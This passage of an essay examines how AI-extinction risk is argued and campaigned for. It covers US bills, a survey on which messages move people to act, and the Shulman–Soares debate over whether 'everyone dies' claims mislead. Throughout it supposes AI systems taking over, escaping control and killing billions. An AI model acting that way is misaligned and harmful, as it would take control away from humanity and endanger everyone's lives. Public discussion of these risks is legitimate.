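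Bills on nearer harms have got further than bills against superintelligence. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. That year California also passed a law requiring companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law.

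That comparison is not fair, since a ban on superintelligence would require far more of companies than a rule about fake images. The two kinds of law also don't always compete. A pause in development would delay a takeover and might delay job losses too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such standards could cover both a chatbot that harms children and an AI that tries to escape control.

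### Do the atoms help?

The people who most want to prevent extinction disagree about whether to talk about it. Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules against catastrophic risks but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages on six themes, four messages at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

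They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that resemble nothing in their lives. Nobody has experienced "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines". They contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities.

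The test has limits. The people who ran it work for campaign and policy groups, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician. It also compared broad themes, so it doesn't show whether people would respond better to a message about extinction that left out the claim about atoms. And winning a law on children's chatbots does not necessarily make a takeover less likely.

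The software writer Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blames their tone. He believes AI safety researchers are sincere, but finds it strange that they discuss the deaths of everyone they know in the language of a technical report. He complains that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% as if it were "a fun little factoid". He finds protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe.

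Yudkowsky's line about atoms is useful because it explains in a few words that an AI could kill people without hating them, a point that films about murderous robots usually get wrong. But it directs attention to human bodies, the least valuable of the resources an AI might take. Pinker began his list of preposterous scenarios with the AI that consumes our bodies, and a reader who agrees with him may not read on to the arguments about waste heat or farmland.

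A more serious objection is that the rhetoric could mislead people. Carl Shulman, who wrote a paper on AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2010, raised it in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If an AI takeover would probably leave many people alive, he said, telling them that they will almost certainly die is "deceptive rhetoric that could scare people" into giving AI risk more weight than they otherwise would. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

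Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on in one solar system with poor technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. In every plausible future he could see after a takeover, people suffered something he counted "pretty squarely" as death. He also doubted that most people would care mainly about themselves and their families if they thought about it.

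So Soares was not saying something he believed to be false. But Shulman had also asked whether he had checked the claim as carefully as he would have checked an inconvenient one, and Soares had already admitted that he did not think about the question much. He also uses "death" more broadly than most listeners would assume, to include an AI replacing humanity with an improved imitation.

Campaigners would lose little by making more careful claims. Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, but wrote in the same discussion that the risk would be unacceptable whether the figure was 10%, 50% or 90%. That AI might take power, and that billions of people could die as a result, is already a strong reason to act. Campaigners don't also have to defend the claim that AI would take human bodies apart for resources.
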